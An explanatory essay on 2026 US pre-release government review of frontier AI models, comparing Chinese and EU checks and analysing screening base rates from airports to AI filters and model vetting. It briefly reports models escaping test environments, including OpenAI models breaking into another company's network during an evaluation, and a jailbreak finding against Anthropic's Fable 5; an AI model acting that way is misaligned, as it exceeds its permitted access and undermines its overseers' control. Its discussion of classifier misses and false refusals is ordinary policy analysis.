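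Early access for partners may be the most useful part of the process. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, banks and power companies can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals get access to the model. A review that never blocked a release could still reduce risk this way, if the right partners get access and have time to fix what they find. The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them are not public.

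Axios also reports that the models would be kept in high-security environments during the review, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible instead of early versions. That lets reviewers see roughly what customers will see, safeguards included. But it leaves little time to correct a serious fault, and it comes too late to prevent the escapes from test environments that Jacobs complained of. In one such escape, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's network during an internal evaluation, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), which five senators signed.

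Under the order, officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not require them to publish the assessments or report to Congress. Axios reports that officials from various parts of the administration conduct the review and no single agency is in charge, so it is hard to tell who would approve a model or whom a company would ask to explain a decision.

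The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government has published no pass mark and has no power to extend the 30 days. As the order is written, a developer that disliked the government's findings could still release the model.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

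At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company description quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records of the review system, says in its court brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

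According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the letter imposed an "is informed" licence requirement under Part 744 of the export rules. The department did not rely on Executive Order 14409. To impose this kind of requirement, the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to supply a particular item to particular recipients. The duty begins when the company receives the letter, without prior public notice or consultation. Officials used the same kind of letter in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

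It was much less clear that the law covered chatbots. When a customer abroad sends a question to a model on an American server and gets a reply, the model stays on the server. According to the Harvard essay, it is unsettled whether the provider has exported anything. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

The letter gave no specific reason beyond national security. According to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The senators' letter says the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said, in a statement quoted by LBC, that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

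Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was probably right if the finding was as narrow as the later description suggests. Testers who work at it can find some way around the safeguards of almost any model, so the seriousness of a jailbreak depends on how much dangerous help it releases and how hard it is to use. The Commerce Department has not published the evidence needed to judge either. The order was also a poor remedy, because a jailbreak works just as well for Americans as for foreigners, and restricting only foreign users would have left the danger in place at home. The order may have covered only foreigners because export law was the tool available.

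In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic still supported a government veto, as Amodei had two days earlier, but wanted it to come through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A private negotiation followed instead. On 26 June the department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and both models were available again by 1 July.

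Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any standard process for evaluating such risks and of any proportionate remedy. Without these, officials resorted to emergency export controls and closed-door pressure. A regulator with more remedies available might have told Anthropic to repair the safeguard within a week or suspend the affected feature. The disruption to customers should be counted among the drawbacks of screening. However, the most forceful government action against an AI model so far came after release and outside the review process.

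### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 returned to selected partners. Instead it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities in advance, and that the limited preview was "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

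On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which had been delayed for twelve days. Nobody had published an order, a legal basis or a test result. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the green light as the moment government approval became the practice.

The twelve-day delay was short compared with reviews of aircraft or drugs, and the partners may have used the time well. If they spent it repairing flaws that GPT-5.6 had found, the delay reduced risk. Officials may also have needed the time to decide what they thought.

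### Why some analysts call it licensing

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) made the argument in its title while GPT-5.6 was still waiting for approval. After Anthropic's models were withdrawn, it was unclear whether the government was singling out one company. Two weeks later, a similar restriction on Anthropic's main rival suggested a policy for the whole industry.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now makes the main decisions a licensing authority would make: what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. It says no formal requirement is necessary, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic and will treat a request as an instruction. It also cites the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military contracts as a reason to suspect that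 officials could use this power to punish a company they dislike.

The administration says the system is voluntary. The order explicitly rejects licensing, presents the review as collaboration with industry, and criticises "overly burdensome regulation". A White House official told Axios that officials were discussing the next steps with many more companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The Commerce Department's letter relied on national security powers that Congress had granted long before.

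The think tank goes a little too far in calling the June directive a "stark contradiction" of the order. Section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises and leaves export law unchanged. The government could truthfully say that it had created no licensing scheme while using an old power to get much the same result. The evidence of coercion is also thinner than it may appear, since it rests on two episodes. The senators' account includes no earlier request that Anthropic had refused, and the think tank concedes that another administration might have done the same. The clearest evidence would come from seeing whether a company that openly skipped the review suffered for it, but neither episode involves such a company.

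Even so, the critics seem right about the practical effect. A company planning a launch has to consider what officials can do as well as what they have promised, and in June officials showed that they could remove a product from the world market within hours. The arrangement may protect companies less than licensing, to which the Center for American Progress compares it. An applicant for an aircraft certificate knows the standard and can contest a refusal. In August the five senators had to ask whether AI companies would get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines for decisions or any route of appeal. The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

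### The records the government withheld

The White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish the document, and nothing in the order required it to. The order classifies the benchmark but does not call for classifying the rest of the process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that officials presented the final text at a meeting in early August and let nobody scan or photograph it, so participants, including the companies, were largely working from memory. It also found that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that advanced models cause before release, such as the July break-in.

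Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The first release came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it blacked out. He could learn little more than that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

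Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had signed a letter asking for the framework to be published. That month Protect Democracy narrowed its request for documents and reached an agreement with the government over them. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages.

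The reply did include an index, and this is more informative than the 132 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its contents:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering the legal authority for the framework
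- 28 records, almost all of them emails to AI companies, naming trusted partners whom officials had cleared to use a covered model before release

The 28 records run from 25 June to 17 September. The earliest is from the day before both Mythos 5's partial return and the GPT-5.6 preview, and five weeks before the date on the framework. So officials were already clearing customers for covered models before the rules for doing so were finished. The government says it withheld these records because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists. This suggests that companies propose the names and officials choose among them, though the index doesn't describe how they choose.

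The government's stated grounds for keeping the framework secret were national security, a law on sharing information about cyber threats, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of its internal deliberations. As of early November, the framework remained unpublished, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That could matter a good deal in Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested American models before release.

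### The Chinese and European checks

China began checking generative AI services in August 2023, mainly for the content they produce. A company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment checks the training data and the model's answers for banned political content, discrimination, infringement of people's rights and commercial wrongdoing.

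A technical standard first issued in 2024 requires a service to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. These are in effect a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and no Western government has published anything as definite for frontier models. The regulator can stop a public launch by withholding registration. But the rules do not apply to research or to use inside a company, and a model that is very good at hacking could easily pass.

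The European Union's AI Act is closer to Amodei's plan in what it covers. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, which several leading developers have signed, names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

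Developers in Europe do most of this testing themselves, and they need no approval before release. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could therefore do roughly what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic by private letter, but it would act openly under a published law, and the developer could appeal to the EU's courts.

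## Finding rare threats among many harmless cases

Suppose a chatbot only just meets China's standard, refusing 95 per cent of forbidden questions and 5 per cent of permitted ones. If one question in 20 is forbidden, about half of its refusals will be correct. If one in 1,000 is forbidden, fewer than 2 per cent will be. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the base rate of forbidden questions.

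### How likely an alarm is to be real

Let p be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Real threats make up a share p of everything screened, and the screen catches a share d of them, so correct alarms make up p·d of all cases. Harmless cases make up the remaining 1 − p, and the screen flags a share f of those, so false alarms make up (1 − p)·f. The chance that an alarm is real is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

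p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose one air passenger in 100 million is an attacker, and a checkpoint catches 95 per cent of attackers and flags 1 per cent of everyone else. For every 100 million passengers, it will raise about a million false alarms and, on average, 0.95 correct ones, so about one alarm in a million will be real. At the TSA's 2025 passenger volume, this would mean about 25,000 false alarms a day, and nearly all officers would go their whole careers without encountering an attacker.

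Better detection would hardly change this. If the checkpoint caught every attacker, the chance that an alarm was real would still be about one in a million, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would make each alarm ten times as likely to be real. An alarm multiplies the odds that somebody is an attacker by the ratio of d to f, which is 95 here. If a passenger set off four independent checks, each this accurate, the odds that they were an attacker would be close to even. But requiring all four alarms would let about 19 per cent of attackers through, since an attacker would only have to avoid setting off one. Real checks are also seldom independent, because a passenger whose nerves make one officer suspicious will probably make the next one suspicious too.

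Screening isn't security theatre just because most of its alarms are false. An officer can usually find out in a minute or two whether a passenger has a gun, so a false alarm only briefly delays and embarrasses the passenger. False alarms are much worse when no second check can show whether the alarm was right, as when the officer is looking for bad intentions.

### Moving the threshold

The detection rate and the false alarm rate rise and fall together as the threshold moves. Suppose the operator of this checkpoint makes it less sensitive, so that false alarms fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and detection falls from 95 to 80 per cent. Each alarm is now about eight times as likely to be real, and officers have a tenth as many people to search, but four times as many attackers get through.

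Which setting is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, and the formula does not include that. At this base rate, for every 100 million passengers, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds a million searches, while raising the detection rate by one point catches 0.01 more attackers on average. Accepting those extra searches for that extra detection makes sense only if an attack is at least 100 million times as bad as a needless search, which is not an absurd ratio for a bomb on a full airliner.

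An operator can sometimes reduce false alarms, with little loss of detection, by making better use of the same readings. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested software that checks whether face photographs meet the international standard for travel documents. Adding a simple statistical layer cut the share of good photographs wrongly flagged from 14.5 to 4.8 per cent, while the share of faulty ones caught fell only from 95.5 to 93.7 per cent. That roughly triples the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. One rule that asked for a new photograph in doubtful cases, 7.3 per cent of the total, brought false flags down to 1.5 per cent. Being able to send back the hard cases is a large advantage for a screen when, as here, a retake is easy.

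### Watching passengers for signs of intent

The TSA began testing a programme called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques) in 2003 and deploying it across the country in 2007. Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue for 94 signs of stress, fear or deception and awarding points for them. They assessed the average passenger in less than 30 seconds. Anyone who scored above a set number of points was searched and drawn into a casual conversation lasting about 13 minutes, and anyone who scored above a higher number was referred to the police. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and cost about $200 million a year.

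In 2013 GAO counted the results at 49 airports over two years. Officers had referred about 61,000 passengers for the extra search and passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. The TSA's database listed the reasons for arrest as forged documents, illegal presence in the country, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". Officials said that the air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to look for links with terrorism, but that the TSA rarely heard how those investigations ended.

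The arrests are weak evidence that the screening can catch terrorists. Outstanding warrants and drugs are far more common among passengers than bombs, so almost any officers who stop and search 61,000 people will find some. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, made this objection in 2008, when it criticised studies that treated catching smugglers as if it were catching terrorists.

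The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent, offered seemingly better evidence in a 2011 validation study, but GAO found the study's comparison unsound. It set 23,265 passengers whom officers had picked by SPOT's rules against 71,589 picked at random. SPOT was reported to be between 4 and 52 times as likely to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the outcome counted, such as forged papers or arrests. At one airport, however, officers chose the "random" passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind. Officers also knew which passengers had been picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers picked by SPOT started with the points that had got them picked, so they reached the threshold for calling the police sooner.

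Even if the highest figure, 52, was right, and terrorists give themselves away as readily as people with forged passports, a passenger SPOT flagged would have had only about a one in two million chance of being an attacker. This assumes that one passenger in 100 million is an attacker.

The wider research suggests that the true ratio is much lower. GAO reviewed four surveys of more than 400 lie-detection studies, which found that people were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An officer who flagged 54 per cent of liars and 46 per cent of honest people would raise the odds that a flagged person was lying by only about a sixth. One of the surveys found that police and other trained people did no better than anyone else. A 2010 study of a similar programme abroad found that officials questioned passengers picked for their behaviour more often than passengers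 picked at random, but no more often than passengers who looked like the first group. The researchers concluded that the programme was mostly profiling.

DHS rejected GAO's advice to limit the programme's funding. It said that GAO had ignored unpublished research, that experiments on lying have little bearing on airports, and that SPOT was meant only to send frightened or stressed people for closer screening, not to identify terrorists. It added that removing one layer of security might weaken the others. The objection to the experiments has some force, since few laboratory volunteers have as much to lose as a bomber, but GAO answered that some of the studies involved high stakes, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. The argument about layers depends on SPOT having improved security, which the TSA had not shown after ten years. According to The Fiscal Times, the agency also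 noted that Britain and Israel used similar methods.

The TSA later shortened its list of signs to 36, and in 2017 GAO found that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of them. In another report that year, GAO said the TSA had data on how well its bag checks, dogs and advance vetting of passengers worked, but none for behaviour detection. These findings do not rule out that SPOT deterred some people, but it was a very expensive programme whose success depended on a ratio nobody had measured.

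### Taking temperatures at the border

Health officials at borders have a harder job than airport screeners in one respect, because an infected traveller may not have symptoms yet. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Canada asked travellers whether they had a fever, a cough or trouble breathing, or had met anyone with the disease. *Border Screening for SARS* (St. John, King and colleagues, 2005) reports that 1,172,986 people received this questionnaire between 14 May and 5 July. Of these, 2,889 answered yes to at least one question and saw a nurse, who cleared them. Thermal cameras scanned 763,082 people, some of whom had also filled in the questionnaire, and flagged 191, whom nurses also cleared. Neither measure found any cases of SARS.

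The study estimated that about 1.1 in every million people entering Canada would have the disease, and called the predictive value of an alarm "essentially zero". The questionnaire flagged about one person in 400, so even if it had caught every case, only about one alarm in 2,200 would have been real.

The cameras' failure to find any SARS cases is weaker evidence against them than it sounds, because there were no more infected travellers to find. According to the Government of Canada's *Thermal image scanners to detect fever in airline passengers*, the last traveller with SARS entered on 1 April, more than six weeks before the first camera started work. The same report shows that the cameras were poor at measuring fever. Toronto's airport used oral thermometers to check 733 people the cameras had flagged that autumn, and only 49 had a fever. The two reports differ on whether a good check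 could have worked earlier. St. John and colleagues write that none of the five infected travellers who entered Canada that spring had symptoms in the airport, but according to the government's report, three had fallen ill by the time of their flight.

The United States tried again with COVID-19. From January to September 2020 it screened air passengers from China and later from Iran, much of Europe and Brazil, using questions, a temperature check and a look at whether they seemed ill. Dollard, Griffin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers*, give the results:

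- officials screened 766,044 travellers
- 298 met the criteria for a health assessment
- 35 of these had a test for the virus
- nine tested positive, or one for every 85,000 people screened

This screening failed because it missed infected people, not because it raised too many false alarms. About 3 per cent of the people referred turned out to be infected, a far higher share than was possible with SARS screening. Another 14 travellers with confirmed infections were identified in other ways, such as through reports from airlines, and there were probably many more whom nobody connected with a flight. People can spread the virus before they feel ill or without ever feeling ill, and feverish passengers can take medicine to lower their temperature before landing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the programme, paid DHS about $57 million to support it, and that payment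 alone comes to more than $6 million for each case the screening found.

The CDC ended the screening on 14 September 2020 and recommended testing travellers before and after flights, which can detect infections without symptoms. Its staff still thought the airport measures might have helped by discouraging sick people from flying and telling arrivals to stay at home for 14 days. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Theresa Tam, a co-author of the SARS study and later Canada's chief public health officer, made a similar defence of border measures, though not of thermal scanners. She said people pay attention when they cross a border, so it is a good time to tell them what to do if they fall ill.

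Canada nevertheless announced temperature checks for air travellers in June 2020. CIC News' *Canada to check temperatures of travelers* (2020) reports that a passenger with a fever on two readings ten minutes apart would have to wait 14 days before trying to board again. The SARS study had found no data to support the argument that such checks reassure people, and it warned that any reassurance might vanish as soon as the first infected traveller got past the machines. Leaflets can tell travellers what to do after landing without the need for cameras.

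### Registering visitors by nationality

Another way to deal with a low base rate is to screen only a group in which threats seem more likely. The United States did this from September 2002 with the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS). It applied mainly to men and boys aged 16 or over visiting from 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities. Immigration officers interviewed and photographed them, and checked their fingerprints against records of wanted criminals and known terrorists. Visitors had to return for another interview after 30 days and then every year.

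DHS's *Changes to National Security Entry/Exit Registration System (NSEERS)* (2003) reports that after about a year the government had registered 177,260 people, 83,519 of whom were already inside the country. The government had issued 13,799 notices to appear, which begin deportation proceedings, and detained 2,870 people.

If ten of those registered had been terrorists, the base rate would have been about one in 18,000. That is thousands of times higher than at the imaginary checkpoint, but officers would still have had to question nearly 18,000 harmless people for each terrorist. They also had no good way to tell terrorists from harmless people. A fingerprint check identifies only people the government already knows about, and an interview has the same weakness as SPOT.

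The programme found many visa violations because they were common and easy to check against records. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *DHS Announces End to Controversial Post-9/11 Immigrant Registration and Tracking Program*, the 13,799 cases came from the interviews held inside the country, so they made up roughly one in six of the people interviewed. Finding visa violations was one of DHS's stated aims, and the department noted that three of the September 11 hijackers had overstayed their visas.

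The record of NSEERS against terrorism is disputed. Rickerd (2011), in *Homeland Security Suspends Ineffective, Discriminatory Immigration Program*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, summed up the terrorism convictions from NSEERS and related measures as "Zero for 83,000". DHS (2003) had already answered that kind of criticism in a fact sheet, saying it had "caught suspected terrorists" and could deport them for overstaying or fraud without bringing a terrorism charge. That is plausible, since a visa violation is much easier to prove. But DHS did not say how many suspects there were, and the Migration Policy Institute writes that very few of the people interviewed had terrorist ties.

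From January 2002, a related programme called Visas Condor required extra security checks on certain visa applicants from 26 mainly Muslim countries. *Crisis Management and Response Post-September 11*, a chapter by the staff of the 9/11 Commission, reports that agencies had completed about 130,000 checks by April 2004 without refusing anyone a visa as a terrorist. The CIA had dropped out after eight months because the checks had found nothing significant.

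DHS stopped the automatic repeat interviews in December 2003 and stopped using NSEERS in 2011. By then it was taking fingerprints and photographs from nearly all foreign visitors, whatever their nationality. In 2012 its inspector general recommended abolishing the programme, but KJZZ (2012) reported that the department disagreed. DHS finally abolished it through *Removal of Regulations Relating to Special Registration Process for Certain Nonimmigrants* (2016), which called the focus on nationality outmoded and said that DHS now preferred to choose people for extra checks based on current intelligence.

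### Sorting travellers before the checkpoint

The TSA's PreCheck programme identifies travellers who are probably harmless. Members pay a fee, give their fingerprints and pass a check of criminal, immigration and security records. They can use a quicker lane and leave their laptops and liquids in their bags. Officers can then spend less time on them and more on everybody else.

This kind of sorting saves a lot of labour but barely changes the base rate. If 40 million of the 100 million passengers join the trusted group, and the one attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting in with them, the base rate among the other 60 million rises from one in 100 million to about one in 67 million. Even removing half of the harmless passengers can at most double the base rate among those who remain.

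Picking out a few dangerous people helps far more, if the information is good. Suppose intelligence produces a list of 10,000 passengers that has an even chance of including the attacker. The base rate on that list is one in 20,000, and the same checkpoint would raise about 100 false alarms screening them. About one alarm in 210 would be real, compared with one in a million before. This is the reasoning behind watchlists and DHS's move from selecting passengers by nationality to using intelligence about threats.

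Both kinds of sorting carry a risk that averages don't show. An attacker who gets into PreCheck is searched less thoroughly than before, and so is an attacker missing from the list if officers relax about everyone who isn't on it. An attacker who knows how the TSA sorts people can also try to get into the group that receives lighter searches.

### Filtering requests from a billion users

A company that filters requests to an AI model has the airport's problem on a larger scale. Suppose it has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are seriously trying to get help with a weapon. If its filter catches 95 per cent of those and flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 950 dangerous people and about ten million harmless ones, so roughly one flagged user in 10,500 is dangerous. If the filter instead flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, and its errors fall at random, somebody who sends 100 harmless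 requests has about a 63 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

False alarms are more common on some kinds of harmless question than on others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block dangerous requests and answers. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, which is much harder. A chemist who asked ten of the harder questions would almost certainly have at least one flagged. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so part of the problem is that small classifiers aren't good enough at chemistry.

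Detection rates are just as uneven. *BioFirewall* (2026) recorded how often three Claude models refused to deal with biological sequences that the researchers gave them to screen:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | none |

Sonnet 5 refused the most toxins, but Opus 4.8's refusals were much better evidence of danger. If one sequence in a million came from a toxin, about one in 87,000 of Opus 4.8's refusals would be correct. Haiku 4.5 refused no harmless sequences, but it refused no toxins either, so a company that publishes only its false-refusal rate tells readers very little about how well its model screens for threats. *BioFirewall* notes that refusal is also an imperfect measure of detection, since a model may refuse a sequence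 without identifying it.

Moving the threshold helps with only some of these errors. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) used a classifier to strengthen models' refusals in languages with little training text. The harmful prompts that still got through tended to lie close to the classifier's boundary, as did the harmless prompts that it newly blocked, which is the usual trade-off between missed threats and false alarms. A better threshold would have fixed most of the failures for Google's Gemma. In most of the failures for Alibaba's Qwen, the classifier recognised the harmful prompt but the model answered it anyway.

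A company can detect threats more reliably by looking at a user's whole record. If false alarms were random and hit 1 per cent of requests, a harmless user who sent 20 requests would have about one chance in 730,000 of setting off five or more. Five alarms would then be strong evidence that the user was not harmless. But a chemist whose harmless questions set off the filter 26 per cent of the time would have a better than 60 per cent chance of setting off five or more in 20 requests. So the company also needs to know something about its customers, which is the case for giving vetted laboratories separate access, much like PreCheck.

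The company's response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be real. Refusing one answer does little harm, and most people will just rephrase the question. Closing an account or telling the police does serious harm, and a single alarm can't justify either if only one alarm in 10,500 is right.

### Vetting a few dozen models

A higher proportion of alarms can be real when a government screens the models themselves. There may be a few dozen frontier models to examine in a year, and a substantial share of them might be dangerous. Suppose that 30 per cent are, and that the tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. Of every 100 models, the tests flag 24 of the 30 dangerous ones and seven of the 70 safe ones. So 24 of the 31 alarms, or about 77 per cent, are real, even though these tests are considerably less accurate than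 the imaginary checkpoint.

The tests clear the other 69 models, of which six, or about 9 per cent, are dangerous. In general, the share of cleared cases that are dangerous is p·(1 − d) / (p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)). At the airport this share is negligible because nearly everyone is harmless before screening begins. It becomes the main worry when dangerous cases are common.

| What is screened | p | d | f | Alarms that are real | Cleared cases that are dangerous |
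|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air passengers | 1 in 100 million | 95% | 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 billion |
| Users of an AI model | 1 in a million | 95% | 1% | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 20 million |
| Frontier models, low p | 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| Frontier models, middle p | 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Frontier models, high p | 60% | 80% | 10% | 92% | 25% |

All of these inputs are assumptions, and the ones for frontier models are the least certain. Nobody knows what share of new models is dangerous, and people who disagree about this share will disagree about how far to trust a pass, even if they agree about the tests. Someone who puts p at 5 per cent can regard a cleared model as fairly safe. If p is 60 per cent, one cleared model in four is dangerous, and announcing a pass could do real harm if customers then drop their own precautions.

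The small number of models also changes where the threshold should be. With 40 models a year and p at 30 per cent, these tests would wrongly hold up about three safe models and clear two or three dangerous ones. Examiners can spend weeks on each alarm, which no airport could do, so they could make the tests more sensitive. If detection rose to 95 per cent and false alarms to 30 per cent, the tests would hold up about eight safe models a year and clear fewer than one dangerous model a year on average. The companies would complain about the delays, with some justification, but examiners could manage eight careful second reviews a year.

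Another danger is that tests of AI models can repeat the same mistake. A checkpoint that misses one attacker in 20 may well catch the next, because a different officer is on duty or the weapon is in a different place. But if a set of tests can't detect a dangerous ability in one model, it will probably miss it in the next model and in competing models. Several dangerous models could then pass in a row, and the clean results would look like evidence that they were safe.

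## How attackers get round a checkpoint

The formula for alarms takes the number of attackers as given, but a checkpoint can change that number, because attackers who hear about it may give up or find another way in. The best evidence of both comes from aircraft hijacking, which was once common enough for researchers to count.

### The sudden fall in hijackings

Hijackings of American carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, according to Rahmanan, as universal screening came in. In the five years before that fall, there were 124 hijackings or attempts on US airliners. Most of the early hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and some to avoid prosecution. From late 1971, others demanded a ransom and a parachute, imitating a man known as D. B. Cooper, who jumped from an airliner with $200,000. The police never found him, but the seventeen people who tried the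 same thing after him all failed.

Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, estimated how many hijackings the new measures had prevented. Using data up to 1972, he worked out how the number of hijackings varied with the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture and the length of the sentence. He then projected the number of hijackings through 1976, assuming no compulsory screening and a chance of capture that stayed at its 1972 level of 81 per cent. The projection gave 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place, though his closing summary puts the upper figure at 67. He attributed about 55 per cent of the reduction to people who gave up because they would have had to get a weapon past the screeners, and the rest to the higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun. Screening probably helped raise that chance too, because a crew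 has more reason to think a hijacker is bluffing if he has just walked through a metal detector.

A rival explanation was that hijacking had been a fad. Hijackings outside the United States also fell, from 174 in the peak years of 1968 to 1972 to 56 afterwards. Landes used these foreign cases to measure the strength of the fad. He estimated that halving its strength in the peak years would have cut American hijackings by 15 to 19 per cent, whereas raising the average chance of capture from 45 to 80 per cent would have cut them by 55 to 63 per cent. If the link between American enforcement and hijackings at home were a coincidence, enforcement should also have predicted the number of hijackings abroad, but he found that it did not.

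The effect of screening is harder to separate from that of other changes. Airlines had to have metal detectors working by 5 January 1973. Within about six weeks the United States and Cuba had agreed to return or punish hijackers, and the FAA had ordered local police to stand at every passenger checkpoint. Courts were already imposing sentences that averaged almost 30 years, and a modification to the rear doors of two types of airliner had made parachute escapes much more dangerous. The share of hijackers heading for Cuba had dropped from 96 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in 1972, as people learned how Cuba treated them.

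Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, studied 826 hijacking attempts worldwide. They had to treat the measures of early 1973 as a single package. After it took effect, the rate of new attempts on flights from American airports was about 80 per cent lower than their model predicted without it, and the chance of an attempt succeeding fell from 30 to 5 per cent. A year earlier, an order for tighter screening had let airlines choose from several methods, including checking passengers against a behavioural profile. That order produced no such fall in the United States, perhaps because would-be hijackers could not see that anything had changed.

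The 1973 package almost certainly caused most of the drop, and screening was responsible for a large share of it, though nobody can say exactly how large. But hijacking attempts on flights from American airports later rose again, to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983, compared with a peak of 39 in 1969.

Dugan and colleagues describe hijackers as weighing the benefits of success against the costs of failure, which helps to explain why the package deterred so many people. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, hijacking is worthwhile for anyone who values success at more than 2.3 times the cost of failure. At 5 per cent, they must value it at more than 19 times the cost. Few people who only want to get to Havana will value success that highly. This reasoning is much less reassuring about attackers who expect to die, or who would regard a dramatic arrest as good publicity.

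### Where terrorists went instead

Dugan and colleagues found that the 1973 measures significantly reduced hijackings by people who were not terrorists but had no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists. However, the estimated fall was about 63 per cent for non-terrorists and 47 per cent for terrorists, and with only 123 terrorist cases the researchers could not be confident that the two figures really differed.

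Better evidence comes from how terrorists responded to new security measures. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of each type of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their model allowed each type of attack to depend on recent attacks of every type, and they looked for lasting shifts when a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists held hostages inside a building all increased. When governments fortified their embassies, sieges fell and, in the long run, assassinations rose.

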